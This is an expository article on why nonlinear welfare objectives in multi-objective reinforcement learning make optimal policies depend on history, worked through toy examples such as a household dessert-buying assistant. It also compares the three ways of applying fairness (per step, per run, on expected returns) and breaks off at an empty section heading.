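# Why nonlinear welfare objectives make sequential policies depend on history

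## Why can an ordinary optimal policy ignore the past?

The theory of sequential decisions studies agents that act repeatedly, where each action brings some reward and also changes the situation in which the agent next chooses. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Most of the theory treats reward as a single number, and in that case the best policy can choose actions using only the present situation and perhaps the date. Welfare functions, which come from economics and moral philosophy, combine the fortunes of several people into one number, and many of them rank an even distribution above an uneven one with the same total. If an agent has to maximise a welfare function of that kind, the present situation and the date may not be enough, because the best action may depend on who has already received what.

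### The model

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that each state contains everything that helps to predict the effects of actions, so knowing more about the past would not improve the prediction (*Decision-Theoretic Planning*, 2011).

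In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) mention a software assistant that shops for a household whose members disagree about dessert. A simple version has two people, Ana and Ben. Each week the dessert shelf is in one of two states, stocked or bare. When it is stocked, the assistant can buy chocolate cake, which only Ana likes, lemon tart, which only Ben likes, or fruit salad, which both find passable. When it is bare, the assistant can buy only biscuits. Whatever the assistant buys, the shelf is stocked the following week with probability 0.9.

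With two people, each purchase yields two rewards, which form a vector with Ana's reward first: (5,0) for the cake, (0,5) for the tart, (2,2) for the fruit salad and (1,1) for the biscuits. An MDP whose rewards are vectors is called a multi-objective Markov decision process, or MOMDP. The sum of the reward vectors over a run is the return vector, which gives each person's total. Two weeks of cake give (10,0), and two weeks of fruit salad give (4,4).

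How to add depends on the horizon, the number of steps the agent plans for. Over a finite horizon the return is usually the plain sum. Over an infinite one the sum could grow without limit, so the model multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf r_t .$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a cake in the third week ($t=2$) adds 4.05 to Ana's return instead of 5.

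### Three classes of policy

A stationary policy chooses from the current state alone. "Buy cake whenever there is cake" is stationary. So is "toss a coin to choose between cake and tart", provided the assistant tosses again every week. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes this point about randomised policies in general. A clock-dependent policy may also use the week number, such as by buying cake in odd weeks and tart in even ones. A history-dependent policy may use anything that happened earlier in the run, as in "buy for whoever has had less so far".

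Every stationary policy is also a clock-dependent policy, one that does the same thing every week, and every clock-dependent policy is also a history-dependent policy, one that uses only the length of the record. Over two weeks, and without coin tosses, the household assistant has 3 stationary policies, 9 clock-dependent ones and 243 history-dependent ones, because a history-dependent policy can respond separately in the second week to each of the four things that may have happened in the first.

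Papers use these terms differently. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) nests the policy classes in the same way but calls the clock-dependent class "Markovian". Fan and colleagues use "non-stationary" for a policy that keeps track of past rewards, while other authors use it for one that keeps track only of time. Definitions of history also differ slightly. *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning* (2012) defines it as the sequence of past states and actions, without the rewards. This makes no difference in the household example, because the purchase determines the reward.

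### What the Bellman equation leaves out

Suppose for a moment that only Ana counts, so that reward is one number. Let $V_t(s)$ be the largest expected reward that the assistant can still collect from week $t$ onwards if the shelf is in state $s$. For a plan of $H$ weeks, numbered from 0, the Bellman equation is

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[r(s,a)+V_{t+1}(s')\bigr],\qquad V_H(s)=0,$$

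where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. The equation splits a long plan into the reward of one step and the value of whatever comes after it. A planner solves the last week first and works backwards, which is the method known as dynamic programming. For a year of shopping it has to fill in 104 numbers, one for each shelf state in each week. The number of possible histories is astronomically larger.

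Nothing in the equation refers to what Ana received before week $t$. To see why the planner may leave that out, suppose she has received $C$ so far. The best total the assistant can still reach is

$$\max_\pi \mathbb E\,[\,C+\text{future}\mid\text{history}\,]=C+\max_\pi \mathbb E\,[\,\text{future}\mid\text{state}\,].$$

$C$ is a known constant added to the outcome of every option, so we can move it outside both the average and the maximum. If one option is expected to add 7 and another 5, the totals are 10 and 8 when $C$ is 3, and 307 and 305 when $C$ is 300. The gap is 2 either way. The Markov assumption then lets us replace "history" on the left with "state" on the right, because the state already contains everything the past could reveal about the future.

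This result depends on the objective as well as the Markov assumption. The Markov assumption describes how the world behaves, but we can take $C$ out of the maximum because the total is a sum. In the general framework of *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, value is a function of the entire history, and additivity is a further assumption that is common but not required. The objective can therefore tie this week's choice to last month's even when the shelf is Markov.

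With an infinite horizon and discounting, an optimal policy can also ignore the week number. Infinitely many weeks remain from any week onwards, and the factor $\gamma^t$ shrinks the value of every option in equal proportion. Every MDP of this kind with a single additive reward therefore has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, a theorem that Roijers and colleagues state and that goes back to Ronald Howard's work of 1960. When the horizon is finite, the best action can still depend on the week (a shopper in the last week has no use for a loyalty card), but it doesn't depend on the accumulated reward.

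### Fixed weights change nothing

Bringing Ben back in does not by itself disturb any of this. Give each person a fixed weight, $w_A$ for Ana and $w_B$ for Ben, and let the assistant maximise the weighted sum of their returns. For any two vectors $\mathbf x$ and $\mathbf y$,

$$\mathbf w\cdot(\mathbf x+\mathbf y)=\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x+\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf y ,$$

so whatever the two have already received contributes a constant again. The assistant can apply the weights to each week's rewards, treat the result as one ordinary reward and solve an ordinary MDP. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, describe this reduction for finite horizons, and Roijers and colleagues prove that in the infinite discounted case policies that are stationary and free of randomness suffice for every choice of weights.

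Such an assistant never buys the salad, whatever the weights. At a stocked shelf the cake is worth $5w_A$, the tart $5w_B$ and the salad $2w_A+2w_B$. If the weights sum to 1, the better of cake and tart is always worth at least 2.5, while the salad is always worth 2. Unless the weights are exactly equal, one person gets their favourite every stocked week and the other has to wait for biscuits. Fan and colleagues describe the same problem on a larger scale, in a hypothetical delivery company that trains an agent to maximise completed deliveries. Service to some locations deteriorates, and when the engineers raise the reward for those locations, others start to suffer. The engineers are in effect manually supplying the memory that the policy lacks, since they look at who has done badly and change the weights.

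### Welfare functions

A welfare function $W$ maps a return vector $\mathbf v=(v_1,\dots,v_n)$ to one number. We need one to rank (10,0) against (4,4), since neither is better for both people. The table compares these two vectors and also includes (5,5), which is one cake and one tart.

| Welfare function | Formula | (10,0) | (4,4) | (5,5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | $v_1+\dots+v_n$ | 10 | 8 | 10 |
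| p-mean, here with $p=\tfrac12$ | $\left(\tfrac1n\sum_i v_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$ | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Generalised Gini, here with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | $\sum_i w_i\,v_{(i)}$, with returns sorted from lowest to highest | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Nash | $(v_1 v_2\cdots v_n)^{1/n}$ | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Egalitarian | $\min_i v_i$ | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Several of these belong to one family, the p-means. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) defines the p-mean for every $p$ up to 1. At $p=1$ it is the average, which ranks outcomes the same way as the utilitarian sum. At $p=0$ it is the geometric mean, which is Nash welfare, and at $p=-\infty$ it is the minimum. Lowering $p$ gives more weight to whoever has least. How low $p$ must be to favour a more equal outcome depends on the case. The ranking of (10,0) and (4,4) flips at $p\approx0.76$, so a p-mean with $p=0.9$ still ranks (10,0) higher.

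The generalised Gini function sorts the returns and gives the largest weight to whoever has the lowest return, the next largest to whoever has the second lowest, and so on. As the first weight approaches 1 and the others 0, the function approaches egalitarian welfare, as *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes. Here too, the parameters decide close comparisons. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, (10,0) and (4,4) both score 4, and a larger first weight would favour (4,4).

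Multiplying all of Ben's rewards by ten doesn't change how Nash welfare ranks outcomes, because it multiplies every outcome's score by the same factor. This matters when nobody knows how to compare one person's units with another's. Fan and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where an agent gathers gold, gems and swords. After they raised the reward for swords, an agent trained on a weighted sum pursued swords and neglected gems, while the Nash agent gathered roughly the same mixture as before.

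The literature uses axioms to decide which of these functions are fair. Monotonicity requires that $W$ rise when someone gains and nobody loses. Symmetry, also called impartiality, requires that $W$ stay the same when people's names are swapped. The utilitarian sum satisfies both. The Pigou-Dalton principle, named after the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton, is the axiom that expresses equity. It requires that $W$ rise when an amount $\delta$ is transferred from a better-off person to a worse-off one, where $\delta$ is smaller than the gap between them.

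*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also requires that the transfer not reverse who is ahead, but the two versions are equivalent if the welfare function is symmetric. For example, moving 7 units turns (10,0) into (3,7), which a symmetric function scores the same as (7,3), the result of moving 3.

The utilitarian sum fails this test because it gives 10 to both (10,0) and (5,5). Every other impartial weighted sum fails too, because impartiality requires equal weights, which make the score depend only on the total, and a transfer doesn't change the total. An objective that satisfies both impartiality and the Pigou-Dalton principle must therefore be nonlinear. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this failure of plain sums as its reason for moving to nonlinear functions.

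The nonlinearity is typically strict concavity, or diminishing returns. Suppose $W$ is the sum of $u(v_i)$ over the people, for some function $u$. A transfer from a richer person to a poorer one raises $W$ only if the poorer person's gain in $u$ exceeds the richer person's loss. For every such transfer to raise $W$, $u$ must rise more slowly as returns grow, so it must be strictly concave. A similar argument covers functions that are not sums. For example, (7,3) is a mixture of 70% of (10,0) and 30% of (0,10). A symmetric $W$ has the same value at those two points, and a strictly concave function lies above the straight line between any two of its points, so $W(7,3)$ must exceed $W(10,0)$. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states the general rule that symmetry and strict concavity together guarantee that every such transfer raises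 $W$. Strict concavity is not always necessary, since the product $v_1v_2$ is not concave but, for positive returns, ranks outcomes as the geometric mean does and rises with every such transfer.

Two of the functions in the table need adjustments to satisfy the axioms. Nash welfare is 0 whenever anyone has nothing, so it gives (10,0) and (9,0) the same value, and *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* therefore restricts the p-means to strictly positive returns. The minimum alone gives (4,4) and (4,9) the same value, so Fan and colleagues break ties on the next-lowest return. Even with this tie-break, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, object that egalitarian welfare is often very inefficient overall, because any gain for the worst-off outweighs any loss to the rest.

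### Where the argument breaks

Let $W$ apply to the return vector of a whole run (applying it to each step, or to averages over many runs, gives different results). Suppose the assistant bought cake last week and buys tart this week. The utilitarian sum gives 5 for each week and 10 for the two together. Nash welfare gives 0 for each week but 5 for the pair. The Gini function with weights 0.7 and 0.3 gives 1.5 for each week but 5 for the pair. The Gini values do add up for two weeks of cake (1.5 and 1.5 make 3), because Ben is behind in both weeks and the weights stay with the same people. They stop adding up when one person is worse off in the past and the other in the future, which is the situation a fair shopper would want to bring about.

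So in general

$$W(\text{past}+\text{future})\neq W(\text{past})+W(\text{future}),$$

and the step that took $C$ out of the maximum is no longer available. Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write the failure out for a whole plan: the best expected utility of past and future together differs from the utility of the past plus the best expected utility of the future. The Bellman equation assumed that those two were equal. Kim and colleagues draw the practical conclusion that a planner cannot optimise future rewards separately from accumulated ones.

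An optimal policy can still ignore the past when the objective is not additive. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that, for a single reward, both linear and exponential expected utility satisfy a Bellman equation. Exponential utility is not additive, but $e^{C+\text{future}}=e^{C}\,e^{\text{future}}$, so the reward $C$ already collected multiplies the value of every option by the same positive number and does not change their ranking.

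This no longer works with two people. Take $W(\mathbf v)=-e^{-v_1}-e^{-v_2}$, which is symmetric and strictly concave, and so satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle. The past again becomes a multiplier, but each person now has a separate one. After one cake, Ana's term has a factor of $e^{-5}$, about 0.007, and Ben's has a factor of 1. These factors act like weights on the two people's futures and change with every purchase, so a policy that depends only on the shelf cannot account for them.

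## Does fairness apply to each step, to each run, or to the average run?

The dessert assistant needs a memory because its welfare function scores the return vector of a whole run. A designer could instead let $W$ score each week's purchase, or the amounts that Ana and Ben receive on average over many runs. The formulas differ only in where $W$ stands:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{per-period welfare:}\quad & \mathbb E_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\,W(\mathbf r_t)\Bigr]\\
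\text{expected welfare:}\quad & \mathbb E_\pi\Bigl[W\Bigl(\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf r_t\Bigr)\Bigr]\\
\text{welfare of expected returns:}\quad & W\Bigl(\mathbb E_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf r_t\Bigr]\Bigr)
\end{aligned}
$$

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) compares applying fairness to each step, to each run and to the average run, which it calls returns of scalarised rewards (RSR), expected scalarised returns (ESR) and scalarised expected returns (SER), respectively. Economists would call expected welfare (ESR) an ex post criterion because it depends on what people end up with, and welfare of expected returns (SER) an ex ante criterion because it depends on their prospects before chance intervenes.

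If $W$ is a fixed weighted sum, the three formulas give the same number, because it doesn't matter whether $W$ is applied before or after averaging and summing over time. A utilitarian therefore doesn't have to choose between them. With Nash welfare, the choice matters even for two weeks of shopping. Suppose the shelf is stocked in both weeks and there is no discounting.

| Plan | Return vector | Per-period welfare | Expected welfare | Welfare of expected returns |
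|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit salad twice | (4,4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cake one week, tart the other | (5,5) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| One coin toss, then cake twice or tart twice | (10,0) or (0,10) | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Per-period welfare ranks the salad highest, because Ben gets nothing in a week of cake and a later tart can't make up for it. Expected welfare ranks alternation highest. Welfare of expected returns ranks alternation and the coin toss equally, since each gives both people 5 on average.

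Per-period welfare is the easiest to plan for, because the planner can treat $W(\mathbf r_t)$ as an ordinary reward and again doesn't need to track past rewards. It makes sense when the good or harm is complete within the step. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car that hits something, where injury rises steeply with the force of an impact but many light bumps don't add up to one hard crash. Per-period welfare suits desserts less well, since Ben can wait a week for his tart.

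### Jensen's inequality and a lottery

For any concave $W$, Jensen's inequality puts the other two criteria in order:

$$\mathbb E\,[W(G)]\;\le\;W(\mathbb E\,[G]).$$

If a policy has two equally likely return vectors, its expected welfare is the midpoint of the line between their welfare values. A concave $W$ never lies below that line, so its value at the average vector is at least as high. Averaging returns before applying $W$ can therefore raise a policy's score but never lower it.

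The size of the gap between the two criteria depends on the kind of risk. If a run ends in (2,2) or (4,4) with equal probability, both criteria give a Nash welfare of 3. If it ends in (10,0) or (0,10) with equal probability, the average of each run's welfare is 0, while the welfare of the average outcome is 5. With the geometric mean, there is no gap when people's shares are the same in every run, however much the total varies, but a gap appears when different runs favour different people.

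Fan and colleagues argue for expected welfare with a lottery of that kind. One policy gives two users (1,0) or (0,1), each with probability 0.5. Another always gives $(0.5-\varepsilon,\,0.5-\varepsilon)$, for a small positive $\varepsilon$. The lottery's expected returns are (0.5,0.5), so the Nash welfare of its expected returns is 0.5, which is higher than the second policy's $0.5-\varepsilon$. But the Nash welfare of every run of the lottery is 0, so its expected welfare is 0, which is lower than the second policy's $0.5-\varepsilon$. Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode and fair only on average across episodes.

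In that comparison, $\varepsilon$ need not be small. Expected Nash welfare is higher even for a sure (0.01,0.01) than for the lottery, although the sure option gives both users 98% less than the lottery does in expectation. Milder functions limit how large $\varepsilon$ can be. The p-mean with $p=\tfrac12$ gives each outcome of the lottery 0.25, so the sure option scores higher only while $\varepsilon$ is below 0.25. With the Gini weights 0.7 and 0.3, the limit is 0.2.

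The ordering also depends on the concavity of $W$. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) compares two lotteries using the convex function $x_1^2+x_2^2$. The first yields (4,3) or (2,3) with equal probability, and the second yields (1,3) with probability 0.9 and (10,2) with probability 0.1. The function gives 18 and 12.02 when applied to each lottery's average outcome. Averaging the function's values over the outcomes instead raises both scores, to 19 and 19.4, and ranks the second lottery higher.

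This matters for Nash welfare because some papers use the geometric mean and others the product. Under welfare of expected returns, the two always agree on which policy is best, since one is an increasing function of the other. Under expected welfare, they can disagree. Compare a sure (3.1,3.1) with an even chance of (2,2) or (4,4). With the geometric mean, the sure option is better, scoring 3.1 against the gamble's average of 3. With the product, the gamble is better, averaging 10 against 9.61. When $W$ is applied to each run before averaging, its scale reflects an attitude to risk as well as to inequality, so a designer who writes "Nash welfare" has to say which version they mean.

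When welfare is the product of people's returns and those returns are statistically independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so the two criteria coincide. Relatedly, *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) proves that for goods of uncertain value, an allocation that maximises Nash welfare (there the product) ex ante also maximises it ex post. In the lottery of Fan and colleagues, the returns are completely dependent, because one user wins exactly when the other loses.

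The same contrast appears with egalitarian welfare. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), which studies where to place a facility that several people must travel to, compares the largest expected cost with the expected largest cost. Suppose two people live at opposite ends of a street one kilometre long. If a coin decides which end gets the facility, each expects to walk 0.5 km, so the largest expected cost is 0.5 km. But one of them always walks the full kilometre, so the expected largest cost is 1 km. If the facility is in the middle, both measures are 0.5 km. The expected largest cost is still an average, so good outcomes can offset an occasional very unfair one. Some work on fair division uses a stricter standard, under which every possible outcome must be fair.

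### Does a fair lottery have value before the draw?

The choice between the two criteria repeats an old dispute in welfare economics. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that three assumptions lead to utilitarianism. Every individual evaluates lotteries by expected utility, society does so too, and society respects unanimous preferences (the Pareto principle). Society must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual expected utilities, which Segal writes as

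$$W(p)=\alpha_1\,\mathbb E[u_1(p)]+\dots+\alpha_n\,\mathbb E[u_n(p)].$$

Suppose Ana and Ben both want the only cake, and their weights are equal. The formula gives the same score whether we hand the cake to Ana, hand it to Ben or toss a coin for it. Diamond (1967) objected in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* that the toss is better because it gives both of them a chance.

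Ex ante fairness conflicts with the independence axiom, one of the axioms behind expected utility. The axiom implies that if two results are equally good, exchanging one for the other inside a lottery leaves the lottery equally good. Suppose "cake for Ana" and "cake for Ben" are equally good. A coin toss is "cake for Ana" with half of its probability exchanged for "cake for Ben", so the axiom makes the toss exactly as good as either result, whereas ex ante fairness favours the toss because it gives both people a chance. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* generalises this conflict and shows that even very weak notions of ex ante fairness contradict the axiom.

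Diamond's objection still applies if the agent averages a concave $W$ over runs. With a cake worth 5, expected Nash welfare is 0 whether the agent gives the cake to one person, gives it to the other, or tosses a coin. Any other symmetric $W$ also scores the three options equally. Applying Nash welfare to expected returns instead gives the toss a score of 2.5 and the other two options 0.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* argues, against Fan and colleagues, that only welfare of expected returns can guarantee fair treatment. It bases this on the nonlinearity of $W$, but nonlinearity shows only that the criteria differ, and Fan and colleagues start from the same fact. Diamond's example gives a better reason, because expected welfare is the same whether an agent favours Ana in every run or tosses a coin at the start of each run to decide whom to favour.

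The case for counting only outcomes starts from the fact that, before the coin lands, the evaluator already knows that one person will have the cake and the other will have nothing. The evaluator doesn't know which person will have it, but to an impartial evaluator that doesn't matter. In the lottery of Fan and colleagues, someone who chooses the toss over a sure and nearly equal split chooses an outcome that will be worse by their own measure of welfare, whichever way the coin falls. This reasoning is close to the sure-thing principle, which *Inequality and Uncertainty*, a law-review article, connects with the ex post approach.

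In 1975 Harsanyi defended the utilitarian sum against his critics by arguing that when we act for others, we must follow "higher standards of rationality" than in our own affairs. Amartya Sen replied that he did not think a higher standard meant following the independence axiom. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) recounts the exchange and adds that under Harsanyi's assumptions, society cannot be more cautious about a person's risks than that person is, and that this is hard to reconcile with a higher standard.

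An ex post egalitarian faces a different difficulty, because they may have to reject an option that everyone prefers. In the lottery of Fan and colleagues, each user can expect 0.5 from the gamble and slightly less from the sure option. If both care only about their expected return, both prefer the gamble, but maximizing expected Nash welfare selects the sure option. The egalitarian can reply that the users agree only because neither knows who will lose, and that once the coin has landed, the loser would rather have had the sure option. The strength of this reply depends on whether people should be bound by consent they gave before knowing how they would fare. People who buy insurance or enter a draw for scarce places seem to think that they often should.

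Fleurbaey, in *Assessing risky social situations*, says egalitarians must choose between rationality and the Pareto principle. Ex ante egalitarianism keeps the Pareto principle and applies inequality aversion to individual expected utilities, but it no longer treats society as an expected-utility maximiser. Ex post egalitarianism keeps expected utility for society but sometimes overrides a preference that everyone shares. Mongin and Pivato (2018) add that known probabilities allow utilitarians to satisfy both demands. Under uncertainty, where the probabilities are not given, Harsanyi's theorem fails and the ex ante and ex post criteria conflict even for utilitarians.

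The philosopher John Broome gives the toss some value, without making it all that matters, by describing outcomes more finely. "Ana has the cake after a fair toss" and "Ana has the cake because the assistant favours her" become different outcomes, since Ben suffers an unfairness only in the latter. Maximising expected utility then leads to choosing the toss. But somebody has to put a number on unfairness, and a reward vector that records only desserts doesn't include one. *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) also aims to build fair chances into a judgement of outcomes.

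Methods from research on fair division instead draw lots only among outcomes that are each acceptable. *Simultaneously Achieving Ex-ante and Ex-post Fairness* (2020) presents an algorithm under which nobody prefers another person's chances to their own before the draw. After the draw, any envy one person has of another would disappear if one item were removed from the other's share. If the guarantee about chances is strengthened to one based on stochastic dominance, no method can always satisfy it together with the guarantee about outcomes and Pareto efficiency, which means that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

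Diamond's position seems right for a single indivisible cake, where every result is equally unequal and tossing a coin has no downside. It is much weaker where a nearly equal split is available, because the value of a fair chance then has to outweigh the whole loss of whoever ends up with nothing. A planner who values the toss may also want to toss again after Ana has won.

### One run or many repetitions

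Research on multi-objective learning mostly uses how often a policy will run to decide whether fairness applies to each run or to the average run. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) recommends welfare of expected returns when a policy runs many times and the average determines how well off people are, and expected welfare when a single run matters. Roijers and colleagues had already specified that the choice depends on whether returns accumulate across runs for the same user. If every run serves a different person, the average doesn't determine how well off anyone is, even over thousands of runs, because each person experiences only one.

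They illustrate this with drug treatment. A policy might give one patient the greatest relief but the worst side effects, and the next patient few side effects but little relief. The averages can look good even though both patients are badly served. In 2013, Roijers and colleagues knew of no work on multi-objective MDPs that used expected welfare. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) still described the welfare of expected returns as the most commonly used criterion in the field.

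When the same people face the same lottery repeatedly, their shares of the total get close to their expected shares fairly quickly. If the two users in Fan and colleagues' example make a new toss for every unit and keep what they win, the expected Nash welfare per toss is 0 after one toss, 0.25 after two and about 0.47 after ten, and it approaches 0.5. *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) justifies fairness in expectation by treating its one-off model as a decision that the parties make many times.

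*Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (Ghosh, 2026) argues that fairness should apply to each run. In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality, such as drugs, and each round can stand for a patient. Earlier work averaged the quality of the chosen drug in each round over many imaginary runs, then took the geometric mean over rounds. Ghosh takes the geometric mean over the rounds of each run, then averages the results over runs, because a trial happens once and nobody can undo it.

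Suppose one drug has value 0.9 and another 0.1, and there are two patients. A doctor could toss a coin once and give both patients the same drug, or give them different drugs and choose at random who gets which. Each patient's expected value is 0.5 under either plan, so both plans score 0.5 on the older measure. On Ghosh's measure, the shared toss scores 0.5 and the split scores 0.3, because only the split leaves one patient worse off than the other.

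Ghosh's measure is stricter and requires the extra assumption that no drug is entirely worthless. Using a worthless drug even once would reduce the whole run's score to zero, whereas the older measure averages that result with others. Given that assumption, Ghosh proves that an algorithm can still approach the best drug's performance at the same rate as under the older measure, up to logarithmic factors.

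The length of a run is not always obvious. For a power plant, Hayes and colleagues recommend welfare of expected returns if regulators cap its emissions over a year, but expected welfare if regulators fine it for each day above a limit. The example makes sense only if a run lasts one day. If a run lasts a year, the daily fine becomes a per-period objective and the annual cap applies to a single run. So the designer chooses the period over which good and bad outcomes may offset each other, and that period determines which of the three criteria to use.

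### Several timescales at once

Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem can contain several such periods. Toxicologists distinguish acute exposure (up to 24 hours), sub-acute exposure (up to 28 days), sub-chronic exposure (less than 90 days) and chronic exposure, and a responsible employer has to avoid them all. The researchers test how this affects a policy by simulating a company with three employees, with skill levels of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.20, and three daily tasks, with toxicities of 70, 25 and 10. Each employee does one task a day and receives a dose of (1 − skill) × toxicity plus random noise. A run lasts 30 days, and the reward vector contains the negatives of the three doses.

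The utility functions are S-shaped. For doses $d_i$ on one day and $D_i$ over a month they are

$$u_{\text{day}}=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5(25-d_i)}},\qquad u_{\text{month}}=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.02(400-D_i)}} .$$

Each employee contributes nearly 1 when far below the limit, one half at the limit, and almost nothing when far above it. This function is not concave, so Jensen's inequality no longer orders the criteria.

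Mertens and colleagues trained a separate algorithm for each criterion, with three random seeds, and compared 50 runs of each policy. Under per-period welfare, the employees mostly stayed on the tasks that matched their skills. Their expected daily doses were 17.5, 10 and 8, all below the daily limit of 25, but 30 days at 17.5 gives the most skilled employee 525, well over the monthly limit of 400. Under expected welfare, the policy moved employees between tasks and kept all three monthly doses close to 400, but sometimes exceeded the daily limit. Under welfare of expected returns, it rotated the two more skilled employees and sacrificed the third.

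The published parameters raise a doubt about the last two results. If all three employees are at the monthly limit, each contributes one half and the total is 1.5. If the least skilled one does the most toxic task every day, the expected monthly doses are 187.5, 120 and 1,680, and the total is about 1.98. The daily noise largely averages out over a month and cannot close that gap, so expected welfare is also higher under the sacrifice than under the balanced schedule. The balanced schedule may therefore reflect where one learning algorithm happened to stop more than it reflects the criterion. This doubt doesn't affect the contrast between the daily and monthly objectives, which follows from the doses themselves.

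Mertens and colleagues combined the timescales by multiplying the daily score, the monthly score and the score of the average month, then used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a policy. The resulting policy assigned the least skilled employee to the most toxic task even more often. They conclude that the company needs more staff or better protection, and that an employer might have missed this by looking at only one timescale.

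Another, simpler cause of the sacrifice is that each of the three scores is a sum over employees, and a further dose to someone already far above the limit barely lowers that sum. Multiplying the employees' monthly scores instead would give the balanced schedule about 0.125 and the sacrifice practically zero.

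## When must an optimal policy remember what each person has received?

Suppose an agent must maximise expected welfare when two gifts, each worth 4 units, go to Ana and Ben. The first goes to either person with equal probability, and the agent decides who gets the second. Welfare is egalitarian, meaning it equals the total received by the worse-off person. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) uses this problem, with two objectives instead of two people, to show that the right choice in a state can depend on earlier rewards.

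In the model, every action in the starting state $s_0$ leads to $s_1$ and yields (4,0) or (0,4). In $s_1$, one action yields (4,0) and the other (0,4), and either one ends the run. The table gives the return vector and the egalitarian welfare of each possible run.

| First gift goes to | Second gift to Ana | Second gift to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (8,0), welfare 0 | (4,4), welfare 4 |
| Ben | (4,4), welfare 4 | (0,8), welfare 0 |

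An agent that remembers the first gift gives the second to the other person, so every run has a welfare of 4. An agent with a stationary policy knows only that it is in $s_1$, which is the same state whoever got the first gift. If it gives the second gift to Ana with probability $q$, its expected welfare is

$$\tfrac12\,(1-q)\cdot 4+\tfrac12\,q\cdot 4=2 .$$

The $q$ cancels, so the agent averages 2 whether it always favours Ana, always favours Ben or tosses a coin.

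The Markov assumption holds here because the first gift doesn't change what the two actions do. Under the utilitarian sum, every outcome in the table scores 8, so remembering the first gift doesn't help. Under the Gini function with weights 0.7 and 0.3, an outcome of (8,0) scores 2.4, so a stationary policy averages 3.2 and loses 20% of the achievable welfare instead of half.

### How much can forgetting cost?

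With more people, the loss can be much larger. Fan and colleagues construct a problem with $n$ users and three steps:

1. Chance picks one user $i$, each with probability $1/n$. Nobody receives anything yet.
2. User $i$ receives 1 unit, and the environment moves to a state that is the same whoever was picked.
3. The agent chooses one of $n$ actions. Action $a_j$ gives 1 unit to everyone except user $j$.

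If the agent chooses $a_i$, everyone ends up with 1 unit and Nash welfare is 1. If it chooses any other $a_j$, user $i$ has 2 units and user $j$ has none, so Nash welfare is 0. A stationary policy has to choose $a_j$ with some fixed probability $p_j$, whoever was picked. Its expected welfare is therefore

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1n\,p_i=\frac1n ,$$

because the probabilities $p_i$ add up to 1. An agent that remembers who was picked scores 1 in every run. With two users, this is the gift problem with smaller gifts. With 100 users, the best stationary policy earns 1% of what is possible.

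Much of this loss arises because one person with nothing makes Nash welfare 0. If all the users started with 1 unit each, a wrong choice would leave one user with 3, one with 1 and the rest with 2. For ten users, the geometric mean would be about 1.94, compared with 2 after the right choice, and a stationary policy would average about 1.95. The percentage loss would shrink as the number of users grew. The construction rules out any general guarantee for stationary policies under Nash welfare, but losses as large as the one it produces need not be common.

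Fan and colleagues also ran an experiment in a simulated taxi world, where an agent carries one passenger at a time along several routes and each route counts as a separate user. After training, the agent chose actions using the same table of estimated future rewards in two ways, either adding the rewards collected so far to the estimates or ignoring past rewards. Adding past rewards produced higher Nash welfare and a higher utilitarian average.

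The researchers didn't search for the best stationary policy, so this experiment doesn't measure what one could achieve. They say such a policy would have to send the taxi around a large loop that serves every route in turn. The taxi's position on the loop would determine which route comes next, partly replacing a record of past trips. But the taxi would drive further than under a policy with memory, which can serve one route several times before switching.

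### What a clock can do

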